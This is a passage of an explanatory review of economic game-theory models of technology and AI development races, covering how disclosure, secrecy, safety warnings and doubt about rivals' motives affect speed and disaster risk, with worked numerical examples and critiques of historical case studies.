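At maximum enmity, this requires μ to be above 3. But under the 2013 formulas, public knowledge is already riskier at μ = 2, with a disaster risk of 0.417 compared with 0.333 under private knowledge.

The cube is probably a slip. When μ is at least 1 + η, public knowledge is riskier if

η/μ − η²/(3μ²) > (1 + η)²/(3μ²),

which rearranges to μ > ((η + 1)² + η²)/(3η), with a square where the published condition has a cube. This corrected cutoff applies when η is at most about 0.62. At higher enmity, the crossing happens at a μ below 1 + η, where the other formula for private risk applies. At η = 1, public risk then exceeds private risk by (μ − 1)³/(3μ²), so public knowledge is riskier at any μ above 1.

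| Enmity | Published cutoff for μ | Cutoff from the 2013 formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.42 | 1.67 |
| 0.9 | 2.84 | 1.44 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 1.00 |

Over this range, the published cutoff rises with enmity, while the correct cutoff falls. A reader relying on the published condition would conclude that bitter rivals can share information more safely than mild ones, when the opposite is true.

At η = 0.9, the correct cutoff is almost exactly the value of μ in Emery-Xu and colleagues' figure. This is why public and private risk are equal in the last row of the previous table.

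### When the loser's safety also counts

In the model so far, only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this assumption by making overall safety a weighted average, γ times the winner's safety level plus (1 − γ) times the loser's, with γ between 0.5 and 1. A losing developer might cause a disaster by, for example, running dangerous tests before the race ends.

If nobody knows any capabilities, the safety level is multiplied by γ + (1 − γ)(1 − η). In a fully decisive race with η = 1 and μ = 2, both developers choose full safety when only the winner's safety matters. When both developers' safety matters equally, they choose 0.5 and the risk rises from 0 to 50 percent. Each developer's caution slows only that developer, but each now controls only half of the result. Economists call this a public-good problem, and it also explains why countries cut carbon emissions too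 little.

When capabilities are private and enmity is below 1, a weak developer that expects to lose has a reason to be careful, because its rival's success is worth something to it and its own safety level affects the outcome. This works against the public-good effect, which Emery-Xu and colleagues find is stronger. In their simulations at m = 5 and m = 10, risk rises as the loser's share grows, whatever the developers know. The results for private knowledge rest on an extension of the same faulty formula, so the results for no knowledge and public knowledge are better evidence.

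In a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager suggest that if losers can cause disasters, policymakers should pay more attention to the most capable developers, for instance by encouraging others to share safety knowledge with them. Leaders do have more reason to skimp on safety in this case, but the argument for focusing on them is not clear-cut. When capabilities are public and luck plays a part, the laggard is still the more reckless of the two, and its choices now affect the risk of disaster even when it loses.

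The summary also uses the model to explain why leading AI laboratories publish their capabilities and still invest in safety, a combination the 2013 model seems to rule out for close rivals. Luck can explain this behaviour, since equally capable developers choose some safety at any finite m. However, low enmity, regulation and fear of losing customers could also produce it, and the model cannot be used to tell these explanations apart.

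### Missiles, satellites and bombs

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with four historical cases, one for each combination of private or public capabilities and a small or large gap.

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Private capabilities | South Africa's nuclear programme (low risk) | Missile race of the 1950s (high risk) |
| Public capabilities | Space race (high risk) | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (low risk) |

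The missile race is the most detailed example. In October 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. The United States tested its first in 1958 and began to build them quickly. In 1961, when it had 40, it learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the United States took risks because it wrongly believed it was weak, as a weak developer does when capabilities are private.

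The timing fits this explanation poorly. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000 missiles, and had built about 96 percent of them after learning it was ahead. A mistaken belief about being behind may have started the buildup, but cannot explain why the buildup continued. The case also concerns the number of missiles rather than the safety of a new technology, and Emery-Xu and colleagues distinguish these two kinds of race at the start of their paper.

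According to the published account, the Soviet Union exaggerated its capability in the hope that the United States would give up. In an August 2023 draft, Emery-Xu and colleagues instead emphasised that Soviet leaders knew they were ahead and so developed missiles more slowly. Both accounts fit the model, which suggests that it rules out few explanations of the history. The model also doesn't address whether a developer gains by bluffing or by disclosing its capability, because it fixes in advance what each side knows.

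The United States gave its satellite programme low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. President Eisenhower then sped it up. A US satellite test failed in December, and a launch succeeded in January 1958. This shows a country racing harder after learning that its rival is slightly ahead. But the model's prediction concerns the risk of a disaster that harms both sides, and Emery-Xu and colleagues concede in a note that the space race was probably less risky than many other technology races. Sputnik may also have raised the prestige attached to winning, which would have sped up the US programme even if the United States had always known about the gap.

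South Africa developed nuclear weapons in secret from 1971, assembled its first in 1979 and had built five more by 1990. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, this secrecy prevented a race. The example would illustrate their small-gap case only if a capable leader were just slightly ahead. But the superpowers they name as South Africa's adversaries had possessed nuclear weapons for decades. No close competitor was trying to reach the same goal first, so there may have been no race to prevent.

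The example of the Non-Proliferation Treaty has a similar problem. Countries such as Argentina and Brazil could have built nuclear weapons and did not, which Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute partly to a large and publicly known gap. But the treaty also offered them civilian nuclear technology, and building a bomb risked international retaliation. Either could explain their restraint, regardless of what they knew about the gap.

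The atomic bomb is the example for decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists still published important results on fission. By 1942, the US and British governments were much more confident that a bomb was possible. American spending on the Manhattan Project grew to 0.4 percent of GDP by 1944, and the project held the first test in 1945 even though the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere.

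The sequence matches the prediction that risk rises with decisiveness, but greater confidence that a bomb would work also made the project more worthwhile, with or without a rival. Emery-Xu and colleagues also cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose. By then the project had no close rival, and in their model a developer in that position would have chosen more safety.

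## Hiding and revealing progress

The models in the previous section fix in advance what developers know about each other. In practice, developers control much of what their rivals know by choosing what to publish and when to launch. Rivals also draw conclusions when a developer doesn't publish or launch.

### Racing in secret

*Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) models two developers that each improve a technology in secret until one ends the race, for example by patenting. Each technology's value starts low and rises in random jumps. A developer can stop at any moment and collect a payoff that grows with its own technology's value, which leaves its rival with less than the rival would have got by stopping first. Until then, each developer knows nothing about its rival's progress except that the rival hasn't stopped.

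In the equilibrium they derive, each developer stops once its value x reaches a threshold that falls over time. Since values only rise and the threshold only falls, a rival below the threshold today was also below it on every earlier day. To estimate a silent rival's value, a developer can therefore take the range of values the rival might have reached by now and remove everything above today's threshold. If 40 percent of rivals would have a value below 5 by now and 80 percent would be below the threshold, silence raises the chance that this rival is below 5 from 40 to 50 percent.

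A rival that stays silent is not very advanced, but this becomes less reassuring over time because the rival is increasingly likely to be just below the threshold for revealing its progress.

For example, suppose that advances arrive once a year on average, and each adds an exponentially distributed amount averaging 10 to a developer's progress, x. The winner gets x, the loser gets nothing, research has no running cost and developers discount the future at 25 percent a year. A developer with no rival gains 10 a year from further advances and loses 0.25x a year by postponing its payoff, so it stops when x reaches 40.

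A developer with a rival also risks losing x altogether. At the start, the rival could end the race only with a single jump bigger than the threshold z, and a jump is that big with probability e^(−z/10). The threshold solves

0.25z + z·e^(−z/10) = 10,

which gives about 36. After a very long silence, a developer assumes that its rival's next advance will end the race, however small it is. The threshold then solves 0.25z + z = 10, which gives 8.

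If both developers could see each other's progress, the race would be over by the time their values added up to 16. Each would be willing to stop slightly early for fear that the other was about to, which would give the other a reason to stop earlier still. Secrecy delays action because this unravelling happens slowly when neither developer knows whether its rival is close to stopping. The public race has many equilibria, some of which end sooner, and Hopenhayn and Squintani compare the secret race with the longest.

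Secrecy delays the developers, but a team that shared the payoffs would wait even longer, provided that each developer's payoff depends only on its own technology. If developers spend the extra time on testing, secrecy should make the final product safer, which fits Armstrong and colleagues' finding that knowledge of capabilities can be dangerous. But the model doesn't include the possibility of a disaster, and x could just as well measure raw power.

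Stronger patent rights can delay disclosure in this model. They raise the value of stopping now, but also the value of waiting for something better to patent. If the example includes a running cost of 5 a year, the late threshold is 3 when a patent lets the winner keep 80 percent of x, and 4 when it lets the winner keep all of x. The delay occurs because research is expensive. If the main expense were developing the patented product, stronger patents would speed up disclosure.

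Hopenhayn and Squintani suggest that industrial espionage, by making progress less private, helps explain why US patenting accelerated from the mid-1980s. The acceleration is weak support for the theory, since Congress and the courts were strengthening patents at about the same time. They present espionage as an additional explanation alongside these legal changes.

### When the launch is hidden too

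A developer in that model always knows whether the race is still on. In *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (Bai, 2022), developers don't know this. Two developers are unsure whether a technology works, and each can pay for research before making an irreversible choice to launch or withdraw. Research can prove that the technology works or that it doesn't, and a developer that has found neither proof gradually becomes more optimistic. Neither developer sees the other's results or choice, so neither learns anything from the other's silence.

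A developer with no rival would research until it was confident enough to act, but one with a rival has to weigh the value of more research against the risk that its rival acts first. If it launched on a predictable date, its rival could launch just before. So when both start out fairly pessimistic, they research for a while and then stop at a random time.

When they start out more optimistic, they may do no research at all. Suppose both think the technology has an 80 percent chance of working, with these payoffs:

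| | Technology works | Technology fails |
|---|---|---|
| Launch first or alone | 10 | −10 |
| Launch at the same time | 1 | −14 |
| Launch second | −4 | −16 |
| Withdraw | 0 | 0 |

In one equilibrium, each developer launches immediately with probability 75 percent and otherwise withdraws. Launching is worth 6 on average if the rival withdraws and −2 if the rival launches too, so its overall average is zero, the same as withdrawing. If one developer could wait a moment for a free test of whether the technology works, even a good result would be useless, because launching late would be worth 0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 4, or −0.5, which is worse than withdrawing. If coming second with a working technology were better than staying out, rather than worse, the test would be worth waiting for.

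Bai finds that developers do less research when they can't see whether a rival has launched, because they fear they have already lost the lead. So hiding progress can slow a race, while hiding launches speeds it up.

### Announcing a partial success

Developers can also choose to reveal their progress. *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek, 2021) models two firms that each need two breakthroughs to win a patent. A firm's effort, e, is the rate at which it makes breakthroughs, and it costs ½αe² per unit of time. A firm can prove that it has made its first breakthrough without giving away any technology, but it cannot prove that it hasn't made one.

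Firms' incentives to hide or reveal progress come from what they would do if all progress were public. With a prize of 1, α = 1 and a discount rate of 0.1, the model gives these efforts.

| Position | Effort |
|---|---|
| Both need two breakthroughs | 0.35 |
| Needs two, rival needs one | 0.25 |
| Needs one, rival needs two | 0.47 |
| Both need one | 0.70 |

As in the research races described earlier, a firm puts in less effort when it falls behind and more when its rival catches up. Announcing progress therefore helps a firm only if its rival is behind and likely to stay behind.

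Announcing also leaves a firm less informed than its competitor. Once one firm has announced, the other never does, because announcing would only provoke a rival that is one step from winning. The firm that announced must then guess how close its competitor is, while the competitor knows exactly how far along both firms are.

Whether announcing pays depends on the difficulty of the research, which Kocourek measures as αr/v, where r is the discount rate and v the prize:

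- Below about 0.111, firms never announce, because the rival will probably catch up soon.
- Above about 0.171, the first firm to succeed announces at once.
- In between, firms announce at random for a while and then stop announcing, because each would rather the other went first.

These cutoffs come from numerical solutions. They can also be stated in terms of what a firm with no competitors would expect to earn after its costs and the delay. Firms never announce if that is more than 34.8 percent of the prize, and they always announce if it is less than 26.3 percent. But over the range that Kocourek plots, announcing gains a firm at most about half a percent of the prize, so even a slight leak of technology could make silence better.

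*Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2018) includes such a leak, along with doubt about whether the goal is reachable. The first stage of the race is either solvable, at rate H, or impossible. A firm that solves it can publish the solution and collect a reward p₁, but its rival can then start on the second stage too. That stage is worth p₂, and each firm working on it finishes at rate μ. A firm that keeps its solution secret works on the second stage alone.

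Consider a firm that has just solved the first stage and thinks about publishing a moment later. In that moment it might finish the second stage and win all of p₂, instead of having an even chance of it. This adds p₂/2 at a rate μ. Its rival might also solve the first stage, in which case the firm has to share p₁. This costs p₁/2 at a rate H. Publishing immediately is therefore better if

p₁H > p₂μ,

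which Song and Zhao assume. If the second stage were much more valuable, or much quicker, an early success would stay secret.

The comparison changes over time because research on the first stage is costly and a firm that keeps failing becomes convinced that the stage is impossible. A firm that succeeds shortly before its rival is due to give up does better by hiding its success and letting the rival leave. In the unique symmetric equilibrium, firms therefore publish early successes, hide later ones, and eventually quit if they have had none. When the first stage is probably solvable but expensive, one firm working alone can be more likely to finish the project than two competitors, who quit too early because they fear they have already fallen behind.

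Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, reach a similar conclusion about large prizes. Their firms divide resources between developing a product with the technology they have and looking for a faster one. A firm that finds the faster technology can disclose it or keep it secret. Very large rewards for winning the race discourage disclosure, and so does strong protection for prior use, which lets a firm keep using an invention that someone else later patents. Less disclosure slows innovation because fewer firms can use the faster technology. Kim and Poggi also find that if discoveries were public, a firm would respond to its rival's discovery by moving resources from research into development.

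*Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) focuses on how disclosure helps rivals. In its game, AI developers choose whether to release their models openly. Outside contributors improve an open model, but competitors learn from it. Each developer cares about the gap between its own position and its best competitor's, so it opens its model only if doing so improves its own position at least as much as its best competitor's.

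Suppose three developers stand at 10, 9 and 4, and each would gain 1 from outside contributors by opening its model. If the last developer's model would add only 0.5 to the others' positions, opening it would narrow the gap. If the leader's model would add 2 to its closest competitor's position, opening it would erase the lead. The game thus gives laggards more reason to be open than leaders. But it assumes that every developer already knows everyone's position, so developers learn nothing new about each other's progress from an open release. The game therefore cannot explain a release meant to impress investors or intimidate a competitor, or a decision to stay closed to hide how far behind a developer is.

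### Safety warnings as news of progress

Some disclosures are meant for people outside the race. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The company restricted access to the model and started a programme to help defenders fix the flaws. The head of its competitor OpenAI called the presentation "fear-based marketing".

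Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, asks when a laboratory's warning about its own technology would make a rival speed up. A laboratory that finds verifiable evidence that its technology is dangerous can publish the evidence, so that defenders take precautions, or say nothing. The warning proves the danger but not how advanced the laboratory is. But the rival knows that advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often, so it can take the warning as a sign of progress.

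In Ding's numerical example, 20 percent of evaluations find a danger. The laboratory has reached an advanced stage in 70 percent of those cases, compared with 10 percent of the others. Speeding up is worth 10 to the rival if the laboratory is advanced, since there is still a market to fight over, and nothing otherwise. It costs 3, plus another 3 in expected harm once the danger is confirmed. After a warning, the rival should therefore speed up only if it puts the chance that the laboratory is advanced at 60 percent or more. Ding calls this cutoff u, and q is the share of dangerous findings that come from advanced laboratories. A warning can provoke the rival if and only if

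q > u.

Here q is 0.7, so it can. With no warning, the chance that the laboratory is advanced is too low for the rival to bother.

Advanced laboratories lose more than others if the rival speeds up after a warning (3 compared with 1), so they warn less often. This limits how often the rival speeds up. Suppose a warning is worth 4 to a laboratory, before a reporting cost that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 12. If the rival always sped up after a warning, 8 percent of advanced laboratories with dangerous findings would warn, compared with 25 percent of the others. Only 44 percent of warnings would then come from advanced laboratories, too few to make speeding up worthwhile. In equilibrium the rival speeds up after 61 percent of warnings. Then 18 percent of the advanced laboratories and 28 percent of the others warn, so exactly 60 percent of warnings come from advanced laboratories,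 the share at which the rival is indifferent between speeding up and not.

Subsidizing warnings increases both the number of warnings and the chance that each one provokes the rival. The table shows the effect on the probability of an accident, compared with a world where nobody can issue a warning.

| Value of a warning to the laboratory | Rival speeds up after a warning | Change in accident probability (percentage points) |
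|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (no subsidy) | 11% | −0.020 |
| 2.475 | 37.5% | −0.039 |
| 4 | 61% | −0.024 |
| 7 | 100% | +0.077 |

In each of the first three rows, 60 percent of the warnings come from advanced laboratories. A regulator that looked only at the published warnings would notice that there were more of them, but not that each had become more provocative.

A confidential channel to defenders works better in this example. If the channel reaches somewhat fewer defenders but reports made through it earn the same subsidy, about a third of the advanced laboratories that report choose it. The chance that a public warning provokes the rival then falls from 61 to 8 percent, and the reduction in accident probability grows from 0.024 to 0.159 percentage points.

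Ding also proves that voluntary warnings always reduce the risk of an accident if there is no outside reward for issuing them. The laboratory suffers from the accident too, so it would issue a warning only if the precautions did more good than the chase did harm. Publicity counts as an outside reward, so the proof doesn't cover a laboratory that warns partly to impress customers, the motive OpenAI's chief executive was implying.

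The result also requires a lead small enough for the rival to contest. If the rival had no hope of catching up, evidence of progress would discourage it, as it does the firm that is behind in Kocourek's race. Ding notes that a 2026 version of that work by Kocourek and Kováč also concerns this kind of deterrence. There is little evidence from AI development. Anthropic published benchmark results along with its warning, so competitors didn't have to infer its progress from the danger alone, and public records don't show whether OpenAI changed its plans. OpenAI has said that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. This shows that news of progress can speed up a competitor, though in this case the news was not a safety warning.

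### How rivals interpret silence

Bayes' rule determines what a developer should conclude when it hears nothing:

odds that the rival has succeeded, after silence = odds before × (chance of silence if it has succeeded) / (chance of silence if it hasn't).

Silence is evidence of failure only to the extent that a success would have been announced or noticed. In Kocourek's race, when research is hard enough, firms announce the first of the two steps to the patent as soon as they complete it, so a firm that hears nothing knows that its rival still has both steps to go. When research is easy enough, firms keep the first step secret, and a firm that hears nothing gradually raises its estimate of the chance that its rival is one step away. The estimate starts at zero and rises towards a ceiling, which is about 52 percent when research difficulty is 0.1. The ceiling exists because a rival that had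 been one step away for a long time would probably have won by now.

A rival's silence can also suggest that the technology is infeasible. Suppose, in Song and Zhao's model, that the first stage has a 50 percent chance of being solvable and that a firm would then solve it at a rate of one per year. After six months without success, a firm's own failure lowers its estimate of that chance to 38 percent. If its rival would have published any success, the rival's silence lowers the estimate further, to 27 percent. If the rival would have hidden a success while working on a second stage that takes two years on average, the estimate falls only to 37 percent, because the rival would probably be silent either way.

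A rival's inaction is more discouraging when failures are hidden. Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti (2025), in *Information Disclosure in Preemption Races*, study two players who receive separate evidence about the same risky project and compete to invest first. A player about to invest has to consider that its rival may have held back because of a failed test. Suppose the project is sound with probability 50 percent, and a test exposes an unsound project 60 percent of the time and never condemns a sound one. After a clean test, a player puts the chance that the project is sound at 71 percent. Suppose also that there is an even chance its rival has finished testing, and that the rival would have invested after a clean result. The rival's inaction then lowers the estimate to 61 percent. If failed tests were public, inaction with no reported failure would mean only that the rival hadn't finished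 testing, and the estimate would stay at 71 percent.

When results are more likely to be private, players gather more evidence and invest later. This caution doesn't make them better off. When the players are identical and the winner takes everything, competition uses up all the gains no matter how much they disclose. When they differ in how much of their evidence becomes public, Bobtcheff and colleagues find that policies promoting disclosure by everyone can backfire.

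A laboratory's silence about safety is barely informative because so few laboratories that find a danger publish a warning. In Ding's example with warnings worth 4, only 21 percent of them do. An outsider who hears nothing should therefore lower the estimated probability that the laboratory has found a danger from 20 percent to about 16.5 percent.

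## Doubt about a rival's motives

A developer can know exactly how advanced its rival is and still not know what the rival wants. A little doubt about the rival's motives can remove a cooperative equilibrium, even if nearly every developer would cooperate with a partner it trusted.

### How restraint unravels

In the two-country model of Abraham and colleagues, with the same numbers as before, accelerating gains a country 1.2 but adds the loss c if the rival is holding back. A country that thinks its rival will hold back with probability h should therefore hold back only if

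c × h ≥ 1.2.

Suppose now that each country has its own c, which its rival can't see. The two might differ because one government fears losing control of AGI more than the other does. Each c is equally likely to lie anywhere between 1 and 3, independently of the other. If both countries had the average c of 2 and both knew this, they could sustain mutual restraint. There is a 90 percent chance that a country's c is above 1.2, which is high enough that it would hold back if it were sure its rival would.

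The other 10 percent accelerate whatever they expect their rival to do. Both countries know this, so neither can put h above 0.9, and a country will hold back only if its c is at least 1.2/0.9, or about 1.33. At least 17 percent of types will therefore accelerate, which lowers the highest possible h to 0.83, and the same reasoning repeats with that new limit.

| Round of reasoning | Lowest c at which a country might hold back | Share of types sure to accelerate |
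|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 10% |
| 2 | 1.33 | 17% |
| 3 | 1.44 | 22% |
| 5 | 1.64 | 32% |
| 7 | 1.95 | 47% |
| 8 | 2.28 | 64% |
| 9 | above 3 | 100% |

A short proof confirms that no equilibrium includes any restraint. Because c × h rises with c, each country must follow a cutoff rule and hold back if its c is at least some number k. If both use the same k, each holds back with probability (3 − k)/2, and a country whose c is exactly k must be indifferent:

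k(3 − k)/2 = 1.2.

The left-hand side is largest at k = 1.5, where it equals 1.125, so no cutoff satisfies the equation. Unequal cutoffs don't work either, because the country with the lower cutoff would face a rival that holds back less often than it does, which makes the left-hand side even smaller.

Every type therefore accelerates, and each country receives an average payoff of 5 instead of 7. If costs were public, mutual restraint would be an equilibrium for 81 percent of pairs.

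Restraint disappears suddenly as the prize grows. If first place is worth 5.5 more than second, rather than 6, accelerating is worth 1.1. There is then an equilibrium in which the 86 percent of countries with a c above about 1.28 hold back. That share falls to 75 percent as the value of accelerating rises to 1.125, and above that value no country holds back.

Restraint unravels in the same way even if c lies between 1.15 and 2.85, which keeps the average at 2 but means that only 3 percent of types accelerate unconditionally. In the earlier example with two types, ordinary countries could hold back even when 30 percent of countries were eager, because no country was almost eager and so doubt could not spread.

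Making one country's cost public stops the unravelling. If everyone knows that the second country's c is 2, there is an equilibrium in which the first country holds back whenever its own c is at least 1.2. The second country then puts h at 0.9, and it holds back too because 2 × 0.9 = 1.8, which is above 1.2.

### Baliga and Sjöström's theorem

This example applies an argument about weapons from Baliga and Sjöström's *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004) to the RAND payoffs. In their game, two states decide at the same time whether to build a new weapon. If neither builds, both receive 0. A state that builds incurs a private cost c, and also gains μ if its rival doesn't build. A state that doesn't build loses d if its rival does. Each state's cost depends on factors such as its leader's taste for prestige or its access to fissile material, and is independent of its rival's cost.

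A state that thinks its rival will build with probability q should build if

c ≤ (1 − q)μ + qd.

States whose cost c is below μ build regardless of what they expect their rival to do. All costs are below d, so every state would build if it were sure its rival would.

Let F(c) be the share of types whose cost is c or lower. Baliga and Sjöström call the following the multiplier condition:

F(c) × d ≥ c for every possible c.

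The condition means that a state with cost c expects to lose at least c by staying unarmed if all types with lower costs build. By the theorem, if the condition holds, every type builds in the only Bayesian Nash equilibrium, however small μ is. If the condition fails and μ is small enough, there is also an equilibrium in which some types don't build.

For example, suppose costs are spread evenly between 0 and 8, with d = 10 and μ = 0.1. The condition holds because F(c) × d is 1.25c. Only 1.25 percent of states would build unconditionally, but after 15 rounds of the reasoning above, every state builds.

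In this model, a state incurs the private cost c only if it builds, whereas in the RAND example a country incurs c if either side accelerates. The theorem is also stronger, because shrinking the share of unconditional builders towards zero never restores restraint as long as the multiplier condition holds.

However, that condition fails if low-cost types are rare enough, for instance because almost all leaders have costs close to one well-known figure. A tiny chance that the rival is truly aggressive therefore causes a race only when leaders are very unsure how reluctant everyone else is. The theorem also doesn't cover states that would rather stay unarmed than match an armed rival. The moratorium model of Roussel and colleagues has such a state when the feared loss is large, and no amount of suspicion could make it race.

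### Talk that costs nothing

Game theorists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send and doesn't bind the sender. It seems useless here because every state wants its rival not to build, so an aggressive state has as much reason as a peaceful one to claim to be peaceful. Baliga and Sjöström prove that the obvious code, in which states with low costs say "Hawk" and the rest say "Dove", doesn't stop either state from building.

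They then find a code that works, in which only a middle group says "Hawk":

- Very tough states, with the lowest costs, say "Dove" and then build.
- Fairly tough states say "Hawk". They hold back if the rival also says "Hawk", and build otherwise.
- Normal states, with the highest costs, say "Dove". They hold back if the rival also says "Dove", and build otherwise.

In the example with μ = 0.1, very tough states have costs below about 1.20, fairly tough ones between 1.20 and 1.72, and normal ones above 1.72. A very tough state says "Dove" because this stops the 78 percent of rivals that are normal from building, whereas "Hawk" would stop only the 7 percent that are fairly tough. A normal state says "Dove" because "Hawk" would start a race with every rival that said "Dove". Fairly tough states care most about matching the rival's choice, and only "Hawk" guarantees that they will.

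This code also breaks the chain of suspicion. Once both states say "Dove", neither can be a fairly tough type. Normal states then have to fear only the very tough ones, and no types remain in between to spread the fear upwards. The table gives the results for the same example.

| Outcome | No messages | Messages, μ = 0.1 | Messages, μ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0% | 62.0% | 84.6% |
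| One builds | 0% | 23.5% | 11.4% |
| Both build | 100% | 14.5% | 4.0% |

As μ approaches zero, the probability that either state builds also approaches zero, but some normal states still end up unarmed against a very tough rival. Baliga and Sjöström show that this is unavoidable, because a state that always wants to build would never reveal that it does.

This peaceful equilibrium is only one possible outcome. In another equilibrium, both states ignore all messages and build. In a third, they use the same code but avoid building only about half the time when μ is small. The code is also strange, since two threats lead to peace while a threat and a reassurance lead to a race. It is hard to see how two governments would come to share it without agreeing on it beforehand.

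Baliga and Sjöström's historical cases only partly fit their model. They describe Hitler, who signed a naval accord with Britain in 1935 and later broke it, as an insincere dove, which matches the model's very tough type. They treat Ronald Reagan as a hawk whose harsh language about the Soviet Union preceded successful arms control. But in the model a hawk reaches peace only with another hawk, and Reagan made his main agreement with Mikhail Gorbachev, who was conciliatory.

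AI developers have sent similar messages. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed. A developer that intended to keep racing could have said the same.

### Noisy views of a shared danger

Independent costs suit motives such as prestige better than they suit the danger of AI, because a disaster would harm everyone and developers are largely estimating the same danger. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, Carlsson and van Damme (1993) study games of this kind, which they call global games. Chance determines the payoffs, and each player sees them with some private error. For two players with two actions each, they show that only one equilibrium survives as the errors shrink towards zero, even if the game would have two without any error.

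*Global Games*, a set of lecture notes by Yildiz, describes a game in which two partners each decide whether to invest. Investing pays θ if both invest and θ − 1 if only one does, and not investing pays 0. If both know that θ is 0.4, there is one equilibrium in which both invest and another in which both stay out. If each instead sees θ with a tiny error, each invests only when its estimate is above some cutoff. A partner whose estimate is exactly at the cutoff thinks the other's is equally likely to be higher or lower, so it expects to earn θ − ½ from investing. It must be indifferent at the cutoff, so the cutoff is ½. Partners therefore invest if they see a θ above one half and stay out if they see a lower one, according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare.

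The surviving equilibrium is called risk-dominant. In a symmetric game like this one, it is the equilibrium in which both players choose the action that does better against a rival equally likely to choose either action. Morris and Shin (2000) report in *Global Games* that noise often leaves a single equilibrium in larger games too, as long as actions are strategic complements.

The same reasoning makes restraint harder in the RAND race. Suppose both countries face the same cost c and each estimates it with a tiny error. A country at the cutoff puts h at one half, so the cutoff is where c × ½ = 1.2, or c = 2.4. At any c between 1.2 and 2.4, restraint would be an equilibrium if both countries knew c exactly, but it isn't one when they estimate c with these errors. The average cost of 2 falls in this range.

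Above 2.4, noise doesn't narrow the outcomes to a single equilibrium, because that requires each action to have some chance of being the best choice whatever the rival does. In the RAND model, no c is large enough to make a country hold back when it knows its rival will accelerate, so a race remains possible at every c.

The moratorium model does meet this requirement, and noise can help restraint in it. For two evenly matched states at σ = 0.1, pausing and racing are both equilibria when the loss C is between about 1.6 and 8.9. If a state's rival is equally likely to pause or race, pausing is better once C exceeds about 2.9. Small private errors would therefore lead both states to pause over most of the range in which they might otherwise have raced.

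Baliga and Sjöström explain that private knowledge can select a single equilibrium if the players' types are independent and uncertain enough, or if their types are correlated enough. Otherwise, several equilibria can survive, for example when the players' costs are independent but each side has a fairly good idea of the other's.

### Rivals that never stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) consider a starker doubt about whether the rival would stop under any circumstances. Two AI firms advance at the same speed until they choose to stop, and a firm that stops cannot restart. While either is still advancing, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can strike at a constant rate λ. If both stop before it strikes, the danger is over and they keep earning.

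A firm's profits grow at rate α through its own progress and shrink at rate β through its rival's. Firms discount the future at rate r. Because λ is larger than α, a firm would stop immediately if it were sure its rival was doing the same. If its rival stops, the firm finds out after a random delay that averages 1/ω, where ω is the detection rate.

Each firm is rational with probability p, and is otherwise a "crazy" type that never stops. The label is harsher than the model requires, since a firm that simply didn't believe in the danger would behave the same way. The odds of rationality are

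ℓ = p/(1 − p).

A firm that thinks its rival has a 20 percent chance of being rational therefore puts the odds at 0.25. The table shows the value of each course of events to a firm, per unit of current profit, using the paper's parameters (r = 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25) and a detection rate of 0.5.

| Course of events | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop now | 1/r | 10 |
| Rival stops now; firm stops when it finds out | (r + ω)/[r(ω + r + λ − α)] | 5.455 |
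| Firm stops now; rival stops when it finds out | (r + ω)/[r(ω + r + λ + β)] | 3.243 |
| Neither ever stops | 1/(r + λ − α + β) | 1.176 |
| Firm stops now; rival never stops | 1/(r + λ + β) | 0.741 |

Consider a firm that might stop first, in the hope that its rival will follow. This is worth 3.243 if the rival is rational and 0.741 if it isn't, compared with 1.176 from racing forever. Stopping first pays if

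3.243p + 0.741(1 − p) ≥ 1.176.

Dividing by 1 − p and rearranging gives

ℓ ≥ (1.176 − 0.741)/(3.243 − 1.176) ≈ 0.211.

Now suppose that rational firms are all due to stop on the same date. Stopping as planned is worth 10 if the rival is rational and 0.741 if it isn't. The temptation is to keep going until there is proof that the rival has stopped, which is worth 5.455 and 1.176 respectively. Stopping on the date is better if

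ℓ ≥ (1.176 − 0.741)/(10 − 5.455) ≈ 0.096.

Fudenberg and Koh show that when trust is below 0.096, no firm ever stops in any equilibrium, and disaster is certain. Between 0.096 and 0.211, rational firms may all stop at once, but they may also all race forever. Above 0.211, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most (0.211/ℓ)² in any equilibrium. At even odds (ℓ = 1), that upper limit is about 4 percent.

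As probabilities, the thresholds are only 8.7 and 17.4 percent, so a firm in this example would stop first even if it thought its rival was probably crazy. This differs from the unravelling from a 3 percent doubt partly because there are only two types here, so no firm is nearly crazy and suspicion cannot spread from type to type. The danger is also extreme. With λ = 1, a race is expected to last only one unit of time before disaster, and a safe stop is worth more than eight times as much as racing. If λ is 0.6 and r is 0.3, with the other numbers unchanged, the thresholds rise to 64 and 90 percent.

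High trust in this sense also does little to prevent disaster, because a single crazy firm makes disaster certain in the long run. If each firm has a 50 percent chance of being rational, 75 percent of pairs contain at least one firm that never stops. Rational firms stop because that is their best gamble, but half of them face a rival that never stops.

### Why faster detection can hurt

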